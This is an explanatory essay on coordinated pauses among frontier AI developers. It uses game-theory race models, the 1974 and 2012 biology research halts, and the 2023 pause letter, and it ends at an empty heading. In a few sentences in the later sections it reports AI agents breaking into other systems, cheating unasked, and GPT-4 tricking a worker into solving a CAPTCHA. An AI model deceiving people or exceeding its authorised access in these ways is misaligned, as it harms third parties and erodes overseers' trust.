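# Coordinated pauses among AI developers and mandatory AI risk education

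## What a coordinated pause is, and why companies rarely stop alone

In a coordinated pause, several developers of artificial intelligence stop specified work at the same time, each because the others also stop. The proposal concerns frontier developers, the small group of companies whose AI models are at or near the highest capability yet reached. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who favour a pause think that these companies improve their models faster than anyone learns to control them, and that a halt would allow time to catch up. In a June 2026 statement quoted by Scientific American, Anthropic described the aim as letting "societal structures and alignment research" keep up with the technology. Alignment research is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

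Another response is to inform the public about the risks. AI risk education teaches people about the harms AI may cause, unlike the more common courses on using AI tools. Schools or employers may offer it voluntarily, or a law may require them to. Risk warnings, a related approach, are public statements by a developer, its leaders or its staff about the dangers of what they build.

Supporters expect risk education and coordinated pauses to reinforce each other. Customers, engineers and voters who understand the risks can make it harder for companies to race by buying elsewhere, refusing jobs or demanding rules that bind every developer. A pause then gives time for safety work. But people may worry and do nothing, and companies may spend the pause preparing their next model.

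### Pausing and pacing

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing", which he defined as slowing the improvement of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*).

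The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model the distinction mathematically in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a development speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing). Safety, meaning the state of alignment research or of institutions' readiness, advances at a constant speed between the two, and a firm that paces matches that speed. Disaster becomes possible once the most capable model gets ahead of safety, and remains possible until safety catches up.

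If existing models are already ahead of safety, they continue to create risk during a pause. For example, if safety advances half as fast as a racing firm's capabilities, and the leading model is ahead of safety by six months of racing progress, the pause has to last a year. The risk falls during that year but is present throughout. Pausing is the remedy for developers whose models are ahead of safety, and once safety has caught up, they can join the developers who never got ahead in pacing their progress to match it.

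### What an agreement to pause has to settle

An agreement to pause has to specify whom it binds, what work stops, what event or test result starts the pause (the trigger), what developers must show before work restarts (the resumption condition), and who decides these things.

According to Anthropic, as quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), a coordinated pause would require several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions. A capable rival outside the agreement would take the lead.

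The work to be paused is harder to define. The first stage of building a model, and usually the largest, is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Further training, testing, use inside the company and public release follow. A company could stop any one of these and truthfully announce a pause. For example, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk responded to Amodei's essay that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would pause public release while research continued inside the companies.

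The trigger for a pause can be a date, an accident, or a failed dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have designed a scheme based on failed evaluations. A pause can end after a fixed term, which is easy to check but runs out whether or not anyone has solved the safety problems. Ending it when a model meets a safety standard fits the purpose better, but developers then don't know when they may sell new models again. Someone, perhaps the developer, an auditor or a government, also has to judge whether a given model meets the standard. According to Felstead, Anthropic concedes that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical capacity to decide when a model is too dangerous to build.

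Vagueness on any of these points makes the agreement harder to enforce. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, observes that an unclear agreement may leave no clear line between keeping it and breaking it, and so nothing definite for the other companies to respond to.

### A game for two companies

A small table can show the competitive problem. Two companies each decide whether to pause or race without seeing the other's decision. The figures are invented and show one company's payoffs, which include everything it cares about, even its own survival. The other company faces the same payoffs.

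| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 3 | 2 |

Both companies like a joint pause best. If the chance that the rival pauses is *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* has to exceed two thirds. A company that thinks its rival is 60% likely to pause will race, because racing is worth 2.6 on average and pausing is worth 2.4. It will do so even though it would much rather both paused, and its rival may well make the same calculation.

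Now suppose racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first company to reach some breakthrough takes most of the market. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from pausing at every probability *p*, so no level of trust makes pausing the better choice. Even a company that is sure its rival will pause does better by racing, since it gets 5 instead of 4.

Game theorists call this game a stag hunt or trust dilemma when the reward for racing alone is 3, and a prisoner's dilemma when it is 5. Good enough verification (a way for one party to confirm that another is keeping an agreement) can solve a trust dilemma by itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody also has to change the payoffs, here by cutting the reward for racing alone by more than one point.

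Researchers disagree about whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which studies rival states instead of companies, cites work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young that treats the race as a trust dilemma because racing maximises the threat of great-power war and of losing control of the technology. The disagreement is about what the winner would gain. A company gains little by racing while others pause if its own system may well escape its control. A company confident that it can control the system and collect the profits is in a prisoner's dilemma, or at least will act as if it is.

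Having more rivals makes the problem worse. Suppose a company has five rivals, each 90% likely to stop, and one holdout is enough to spoil the pause. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that all five stop is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, which is below the two thirds required in the first game. To reach two thirds, each rival would have to be more than 92% likely to stop. Independence is a harsh assumption, and a coordinated pause tries to remove it by having each company stop only if the others do, with a way to check that they have.

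A pause is also easier to sustain when the game is repeated. In the version with the 5, a company that breaks a running pause gains one point immediately, but loses two in every later round if its rival races from then on. The company does at least as well by keeping the pause if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. Askell and colleagues argue that repeated dealings can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something more like a stag hunt. But they add that if AI progress is fast enough, the contest looks more like a single round, because a company that falls behind may never get the chance to retaliate.

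In a unilateral pause, one developer stops regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that the length of task models can reliably complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, a rival that kept working through another company's six-month pause would end it with models able to handle tasks nearly three times as long. This trend comes from a particular kind of test, and a company can catch up after a pause, but it helps explain why few companies are willing to stop alone. Anthropic concludes, in a passage Felstead quotes, that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

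Fudenberg and Koh find a similar split in their more elaborate game, where firms adjust their speed continuously and a disaster would end both firms' profits. They look for equilibria, patterns of behaviour from which neither firm gains by departing alone. When the risk of disaster is low, pacing cannot last. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. In the middle range both are equilibria, so what a firm should do depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one worked case, a leader whose rival races regardless earns 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit by racing at once, and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival draws level and then racing. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make the leader race from the start. If the rival instead slows down on drawing level, the leader's initial slowdown leads to permanent safety.

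The one clear exception to the rule that nobody stops alone is in their high-risk range, where a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows. This is because the period of safety is worth more to the leader than the advantage it loses.

### How much safety a race costs

Companies that race to develop AI also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, *μ*, and then picks a level of safety, *s*, from zero (no precautions) to one (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, so a weak team can beat a strong one by taking fewer.

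The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. The variable *e* measures enmity between teams, from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the reduction divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a one in *n* chance of winning, and in those cases the reduction makes disaster slightly more likely. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at total safety if that figure is one or more. The probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero at total safety. It rises with the number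 of teams and their enmity, and falls as skill matters more relative to corner-cutting.

The paper has further formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set at 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, they give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
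| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the danger because each team is less likely to win while being careful, so it has less to lose by being careless. Enmity between teams also matters a great deal, since halving it lowers the 60% to 20%.

More surprisingly, the danger rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble than one that doesn't know its standing, because it can only win by cutting corners. When all capabilities are public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is, and if its lead is narrow, it lowers its precautions until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to undercut them.

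However, more competitors can make the race safer when skill counts for a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that setting, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

Fudenberg and Koh support the common view that AI companies should be more open about what they have built, although the finding about information is in tension with it. They add a delay between when a firm builds a model and when its rival can see it. They find that a longer delay makes pacing harder to sustain over part of the range of risk, because a firm can build up a lead before anyone reacts. They suggest that one way to shorten the delay is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer.

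I do not think the two results collide, and the reason lies in what the firms can do with the news.

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and have no agreement to keep, so they can use news about a rival only to judge whether cutting corners is worth the risk. Firms in the newer model watch each other all the time and can respond if one breaks the agreement, so news about rivals makes restraint safe. Publishing capabilities without an agreement might therefore intensify a race, while giving the same facts to an inspector could sustain a pause. Armstrong and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

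### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues ask which features of such a contest a company or government could change. They list five conditions that favour cooperation:

- High trust: each company thinks it likely that the others will cooperate.
- Shared upside: joint cooperation is worth a lot.
- Low exposure: cooperating alone costs little.
- Low advantage: taking advantage of a cooperative rival gains little.
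- Shared downside: the outcome is bad for everyone if nobody cooperates.

In the two-company game, *p* represents trust, and the four payoffs represent the other four conditions. In the version where racing alone is worth 3, the trust a company needs in order to pause is two thirds. It falls to one half if the value of a joint pause rises from 4 to 5, pausing alone rises from 0 to 1, racing alone falls from 3 to 2, or joint racing falls from 2 to 1.

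Education and warnings can change how companies value these outcomes. One strategy Askell and colleagues recommend is correcting false beliefs, such as the belief that companies can safely ignore safety and security risks. If a board comes to see joint racing as more dangerous than it had thought, it values that outcome less and needs less trust in its rivals before it will stop. It also helps if each company knows that the others share the worry. Public praise and blame, consumers' choices and legal penalties change the payoffs more directly. But a warning about AI's dangers may also convince a board that the technology is powerful enough to be worth winning, which raises the payoff it sees in racing alone. Askell and colleagues also caution that adversarial talk about AI can become self-fulfilling.

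Drug companies also gain from being first, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. The paper attributes this to regulation, liability and market pressure, which have raised minimum safety standards. Its examples of industries that police themselves also suggest that outside pressure matters. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because a government regulator backs it with real sanctions.

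Askell and colleagues use "cooperating" to mean keeping up an acceptable investment in safety, and they say outright that it does not mean ceasing to compete. Pausing goes further, and a company that paused alone would usually lose more than one that was careful alone. The same conditions apply to a pause, but they are harder to meet.

### What the models leave out

Nobody has measured the payoffs. The two-thirds threshold comes from four invented numbers, and the percentages in the race model come from a formula with an invented scale. The direction of each factor's effect deserves some confidence, but even that depends on the set-up, as the results on information and extra teams show.

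Some of the models' simplifications make them too pessimistic. Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they acknowledge research suggesting that latecomers often do better. They also mostly treat companies as caring only about profit, which they consider a worst case because people who work at these companies also care what their products do. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and say that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about any of society's losses.

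In other respects, these models are too optimistic. Real companies can break an agreement unintentionally because they don't foresee the consequences of spending too little on safety, or they can misread a rival that is keeping its word. Fudenberg and Koh's game has only two players, as does the race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). That paper also treats its players as identical, though it acknowledges that the real contest may involve private companies and smaller states. Because real rivals are seldom equally capable, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* includes a capability gap. A front-runner may be able to pause from a position of strength, while a laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

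The models' most important omission for judging a pause is how it would affect safety research. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also sets the rate of safety learning from outside the model and leaves investment in safety to companion work. Yet the case for a pause rests on the hope that researchers will use the time to make the current model safer instead of building the next one. Amodei, who runs one of the companies concerned, believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but none of these models can test that belief. If safety work needs access to more capable systems in order to advance, a long halt could slow it.

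## The research halts of 1974 and 2012: voluntary pauses that held

Biologists have twice agreed to stop experiments that might have caused an epidemic, and both times they kept to the agreement. The 1974 halt covered some kinds of gene splicing, and the 2012 halt covered work on making bird flu spread between mammals. Suspensions of biomedical research are rare. *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) names only the 1974 halt as an earlier American case.

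### One laboratory stops alone

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, was preparing to put genes from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* is a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and then postponed the experiment indefinitely.

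Other laboratories soon overtook Berg's. By June 1972 Mertz had made the joined molecules, but she destroyed them instead of testing whether they would multiply in bacteria, according to the historian Yi (2025) in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer got spliced DNA to multiply in *E. coli* using plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. They later got the patents. Scientists then began asking for plasmids to do the tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled in Time's *Doomsday*. The work continued with a new front-runner, which is roughly what Anthropic predicts would happen in a unilateral pause.

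### The letter of July 1974

In June 1973 Boyer described the new method at a conference in New Hampshire, and the participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The Academy put Berg in charge. His small committee met for one day in April 1974 and recommended a moratorium, although some members thought it would infringe on scientists' right to choose their own experiments (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*).

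In the resulting letter, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- Type 1: making plasmids that could give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where those bacteria did not already have it. This included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics.
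- Type 2: linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The eleven signatories, who included Cohen, asked only for careful thought before anyone joined ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, a much larger field. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Their condition for resuming was loose, requiring that somebody evaluate the hazards better or find adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. But they also called an international meeting for early 1975, so everyone knew when the question would come up again.

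Reactions to the letter varied. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, pledged to stop type 1 experiments he had already started. Britain's Medical Research Council effectively banned the work listed in the letter, a year after smallpox escaped from a London laboratory and killed two people. Ephraim Anderson, a British plasmid researcher, complained that the letter was pompous, partly because a printing error in *Nature* made it look as if his long-standing research was on the list.

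In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) says that everyone observed the halt despite widespread dismay, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* agrees. Nobody was responsible for inspecting laboratories, so these accounts can show only that no breach came to light.

### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Peterson counts 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. The biologists had little data, and they thought many of the experiments that could supply more might be hazardous. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to lift the halt without strict categories of restriction. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed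 in six months.

Two ideas got the discussion moving. One was to grade experiments by estimated risk and match the precautions to the grade, so that people no longer had to choose between allowing everything and banning everything. The other came from Sydney Brenner, a British-based biologist, who proposed breeding bacteria and carrier DNA that could not survive outside a laboratory. The conference ended up with four levels of containment:

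| Level | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not ordinarily exchange genes | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | Using DNA from primates, or harmless segments of viral DNA | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria and carriers |
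| High | Some work with highly dangerous microbes | Airlocks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria and carriers |

Some experiments stayed off limits even at the highest level, including potentially harmful ones that used ten litres or more of culture.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents and how the Department of Labor might come to regulate their laboratories. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the next morning an overwhelming majority voted to end the pause and let work proceed with safeguards. Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the statement as a whole.

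A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of the research, adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Many scientists thought the committee's first full draft of permanent guidelines was weaker than the terms agreed at Asilomar, and 48 biologists signed a protest. The committee tightened the draft in December 1975, and NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976, sixteen months after the interim rules. It did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978, by which time further studies had made the worst fears look implausible.

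Accounts differ on when the halt ended. Fredrickson says the scientists agreed at Asilomar to resume, about seven months after the letter, while Peterson and Grady put the end in 1976. The difference matters to anyone citing the case, because the halt may have relied on scientists' word alone for only those seven months. After that, a funder's rules backed it.

### Why scientists kept to it

Scientists had little to gain by breaking the halt. As Fredrickson points out, researchers get credit for a discovery by publishing it with enough evidence for others to check. A forbidden experiment would have earned no credit if kept secret, and publishing it would have exposed whoever did it. In the two-company game, this corresponds to a low reward for racing alone.

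The field was also small, and the signatories included people whose materials other researchers wanted. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the enzyme that cut DNA in the most useful way, and Cohen had the plasmid. A commercial supplier enclosed a notice with its enzymes forbidding their use in the deferred experiments. Most of these laboratories depended on public grants, so defying the funders could have cost them money. Because the list of deferred experiments was short, scientists who complied had plenty of other gene-splicing work to do while they waited for the meeting.

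Berg gives more weight to trust. The warning came from the scientists who had the most to gain from being left alone, and they acted before a settled opposition had formed. They also wanted the science to continue under rules they made themselves, which gave them a reason to compromise.

Yi shows that commercial interests were closer to the research than most people at Asilomar knew, although the absence of money is also usually given as a reason the halt held. Cohen reported the invention to Stanford's licensing office in June 1974, a month before the letter appeared, and Stanford applied for a patent in November, during the halt. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the safety discussions. Boyer co-founded Genentech, an early biotechnology company, in April 1976.

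Compliance then got worse. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, working on the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. After his colleagues discovered the breach, they kept working with the resulting clones and destroyed them only later. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists racing to clone insulin "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech avoided the rules lawfully by synthesizing its insulin gene. The rules bound only NIH's own staff and the holders of its grants and contracts, so private laboratories were largely free of them until the government made product approval depend on following them. The halt had held while commercial interest was mostly potential, but the rules that followed came under strain within a year of Genentech's founding.

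### What critics say about Asilomar

Most of the people who judged the risks also wanted to run the experiments. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the conference an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own, and that the halt should continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The organisers had invited Jonathan Beckwith, a member of the group, but he could not come, and they turned down the younger colleague he suggested in his place. They also considered Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over the direction of research, but did not invite him.

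The agenda was equally narrow. David Baltimore opened the meeting by excluding both the genetic engineering of humans and the military uses of gene splicing. Berg replies that those possibilities were far off in 1975, that the planned experiments were imminent, and that three days were barely enough for the safety question. That is a fair defence of the meeting, but it does little to justify using it as a general model. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's real legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation rather than its particular rules, and self-regulation is what the critics object to. The public did get a say later, when Cambridge, Massachusetts, held long hearings and in 1977 imposed its own containment requirements.

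The 1974 halt is good evidence that rivals can stop together, but very weak evidence that stopping averts disasters. Berg says that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without a documented public health hazard. The precautions may deserve some of the credit, but he thinks the scientists who saw no risk were right.

### The 2012 influenza halt

By 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread between ferrets. In December of that year, on the advice of its biosecurity board, the US government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the main conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work, as Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reported.

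On 20 January 2012, 39 researchers announced a 60-day halt to work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, *Pause on avian flu transmission research*, 2012). The halt also covered experiments with the strains that already spread between ferrets, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). The two leading teams gave up little, since they had already finished the experiments that caused the alarm and were waiting to publish them.

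Michael Osterholm, a member of the biosecurity board, welcomed the pause but told CIDRAP News, in *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, that 60 days was too short to agree on an international plan. He was right, and the halt lasted about a year. By October its leaders were impatient. In *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) noted that Canada now required the highest level of containment for such viruses, while Dutch advisers still accepted an enhanced version of the level below.

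The researchers ended the halt themselves. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* they judged that its aims had been met and accepted the lower biosafety level, with enhancements, as suitable for the work, with stricter conditions where a country required them. They argued that a virus able to spread between mammals might emerge in nature anyway, so the benefits of studying it outweighed the risks. Many people disputed that trade-off, and governments later took more of the decision away from the researchers. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent or transmissible. It lifted the freeze in December 2017 and introduced a new system for reviewing such proposals.

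### How far the comparison with AI holds

People who want AI developers to slow down often point to these cases. The 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause cited earlier pauses in other technologies. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (September 2026) credits Asilomar with doing much to keep DNA research from getting ahead of safety.

The comparison is stronger in some ways than sceptics allow. Insiders with a lot to lose are again raising the alarm. Frontier developers are fewer than the laboratories that could splice genes, and they depend on specialised chips that are much harder to obtain than an enzyme. The evidence of danger is arguably stronger too, since OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems, while Berg's committee had only conjecture.

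But according to the same article, "commercial rivals rarely hold back". Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are competing for dominance before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Berg himself doubted in 2004 that the Asilomar model would work on issues complicated by economic self-interest and deep ethical conflict, though he was thinking of stem cells and modified crops.

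The commercial objection is the most serious, and it involves more than the larger profits at stake. A biologist had to publish to benefit from a discovery, while an AI company can profit from a model without explaining how it built it, or use the model internally to help build the next one. A pause among AI companies therefore could not rely on publication to expose violators, as the biologists' pauses did. The funders' incentives also differ, since NIH could wait for guidelines but investors in AI companies want a return. Companies also cannot count on the kind of government support that British biologists' restraint received in 1974, because President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

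A short list of forbidden work is also harder to write for AI. Berg's committee could name the risky combinations of DNA in advance without restricting most biology, but a general-purpose AI model may acquire dangerous abilities through the same training that makes it useful.

Researchers also had less to accomplish during the two halts than AI developers might during a pause. Biologists in 1975 needed to agree on precautions, many already used in laboratories that handled dangerous germs, and they did so in one meeting. If an AI pause only needs to last until developers agree on testing and security rules, Asilomar is a reasonable precedent. If it has to last until alignment research catches up, it depends on a scientific advance that nobody can schedule, and neither halt shows that competitors would wait for one.

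## The 2023 appeals: a six-month pause and a one-sentence warning

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, asked developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Several of the biologists who signed the 1974 letter ran the experiments they wanted to defer, but most of the people behind the AI appeal did not build the models it covered. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign it. Two months later all three signed a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI, which did not commit them to any action.

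### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI developer to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to cover all the main developers. If they could not arrange one quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

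The institute also quoted OpenAI, which had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast their computing power grew. The institute replied that "that point is now."

During the six months, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent experts to audit. Systems that followed the protocols would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help lawmakers set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, make companies liable for harm, and fund safety research.

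Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 1,100 others had signed the open letter by the time Kahn (2023) reported its launch in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. It later reached 31,810 signatures. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Some early signatures were false because the letter leaked before its release and people maliciously added names.

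Bengio wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he signed the letter to alert the public, and that he probably would not have signed a year earlier, before progress unexpectedly accelerated. The scientist Gary Marcus signed because he supported the spirit of the letter, though he had doubts about its wording.

As far as anyone has reported, no developer paused in response, and no government imposed the moratorium. Felstead thinks the developers carried on because none could be confident that the others would follow, which is what the two-company game predicts when trust is low. Six months later, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, similarly blamed a "race to the bottom" in The Guardian (2023). Musk founded a new AI developer, xAI, the same year he signed. Marcus (2026) does not accept that competition leaves companies no alternative, and writes that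 "it is a choice".

Outsiders would have struggled to tell whether developers were pausing. The blogger thezvi wrote in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that a halt would stop the training of GPT-5, "if it is even happening yet". A developer between two large training runs could have complied for months without changing its plans.

### Objections and replies

OpenAI had published no details of GPT-4's design or training data, so Marcus asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant and how anyone would know. The institute answered that most researchers consider the total computation used in a training run a good proxy for a model's power, and that a pause could apply above some threshold. A government could enforce such a threshold if it had the power to demand figures from developers. In March 2023, outsiders could only estimate how much computation GPT-4's training had used.

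In an interview published in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Tegmark later added that few companies make the necessary chips and that the largest data centres are visible from space. But he also said that models as powerful as GPT-4 could in principle run on vastly less hardware. If he is right, any fixed threshold would let through increasingly dangerous models as efficiency improved.

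Another worry was that rivals would catch up. The institute replied that six months was too short for that, and that nobody wins by building a system that may be uncontrollable. Tegmark called Chinese competition "overhyped". He argued that China had cracked down harder on its technology companies than America had, and that its leaders had every reason to stop a company from building something that could overthrow them.

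Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later explained that he had refused to sign because a pause would need the whole world, including China, and he could not see who would monitor it. He also worried that chips and data centres would keep improving during a long moratorium, so many more people could afford to build dangerous models when it ended. Safety would then depend on strangers instead of a few leading developers who knew one another.

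His example was a ten-year moratorium, but a six-month pause has a milder version of the same problem. A halt in training does not affect hardware progress. If half of AI progress comes from better hardware, developers who stop for six months restart with better machines, and the lasting delay is closer to three months. Thezvi also expected the pause to have very little effect on the pace of progress. He valued the proposal almost entirely as a symbol and as a precedent for later cooperation.

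Critics also said that the letter fed hype about future machines and neglected the harm that existing ones were doing. The institute replied that people could care about both, and that discrimination, misinformation and damage to jobs also needed work. Its letter did raise propaganda and lost jobs before loss of control, and the better auditing and liability rules it called for would help with present harms too. But the critics had a point about the main demand, because the pause applied only to future models. Companies could have complied fully without reducing any harm from their existing products.

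### Whether the extra time would have had a use

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei argued for slowing down now but said that the idea "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody had a good use for the extra time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He wrote that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers can now learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong.

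Amodei runs one of the companies that a 2023 pause would have stopped, so he is not a neutral judge. But he already held this view in November 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported him telling a conference that the models of the day were not smart or autonomous enough to pose much serious risk.

His argument depends on the interval between the first models worth studying and the first ones that could cause a catastrophe. If he is right about the 2023 models, a pause then would have delayed both without giving alignment researchers more time between them. A pause in 2026 falls inside the interval and lengthens it.

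The comparison with bacteria is somewhat unfair to GPT-4. In 2023 the institute already cited OpenAI's finding that people could prompt the model to trick a gig worker into solving a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. Still, researchers can learn much more from agents that cheat and break into computers without being asked.

The letter's defenders have a better answer, which is that alignment research was only part of the plan. Regulators, auditors and liability rules take years to establish, and people can begin that work without a dangerous model to examine. Tegmark complained in 2023 that technology was moving much faster than policymaking. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, a reply to an earlier Amodei essay, illustrates the delay. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but SB 53, a fairly light Californian transparency law for AI developers, did not pass until September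 2025. Anthropic conceded in June 2026 that no institution could yet decide which models are too dangerous to build, a gap the institute had wanted to start filling three years earlier.

However, the institute acknowledged that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped that a pause would create the political will to finish it. A longer pause would have served that purpose better, but the institute's answer about rivals catching up depended on the pause being short. Amodei is probably right that alignment researchers could have done little with six months in 2023. He is less convincing about institutions, which needed to start early, although they could have done so without a pause.

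### A warning with no commitment

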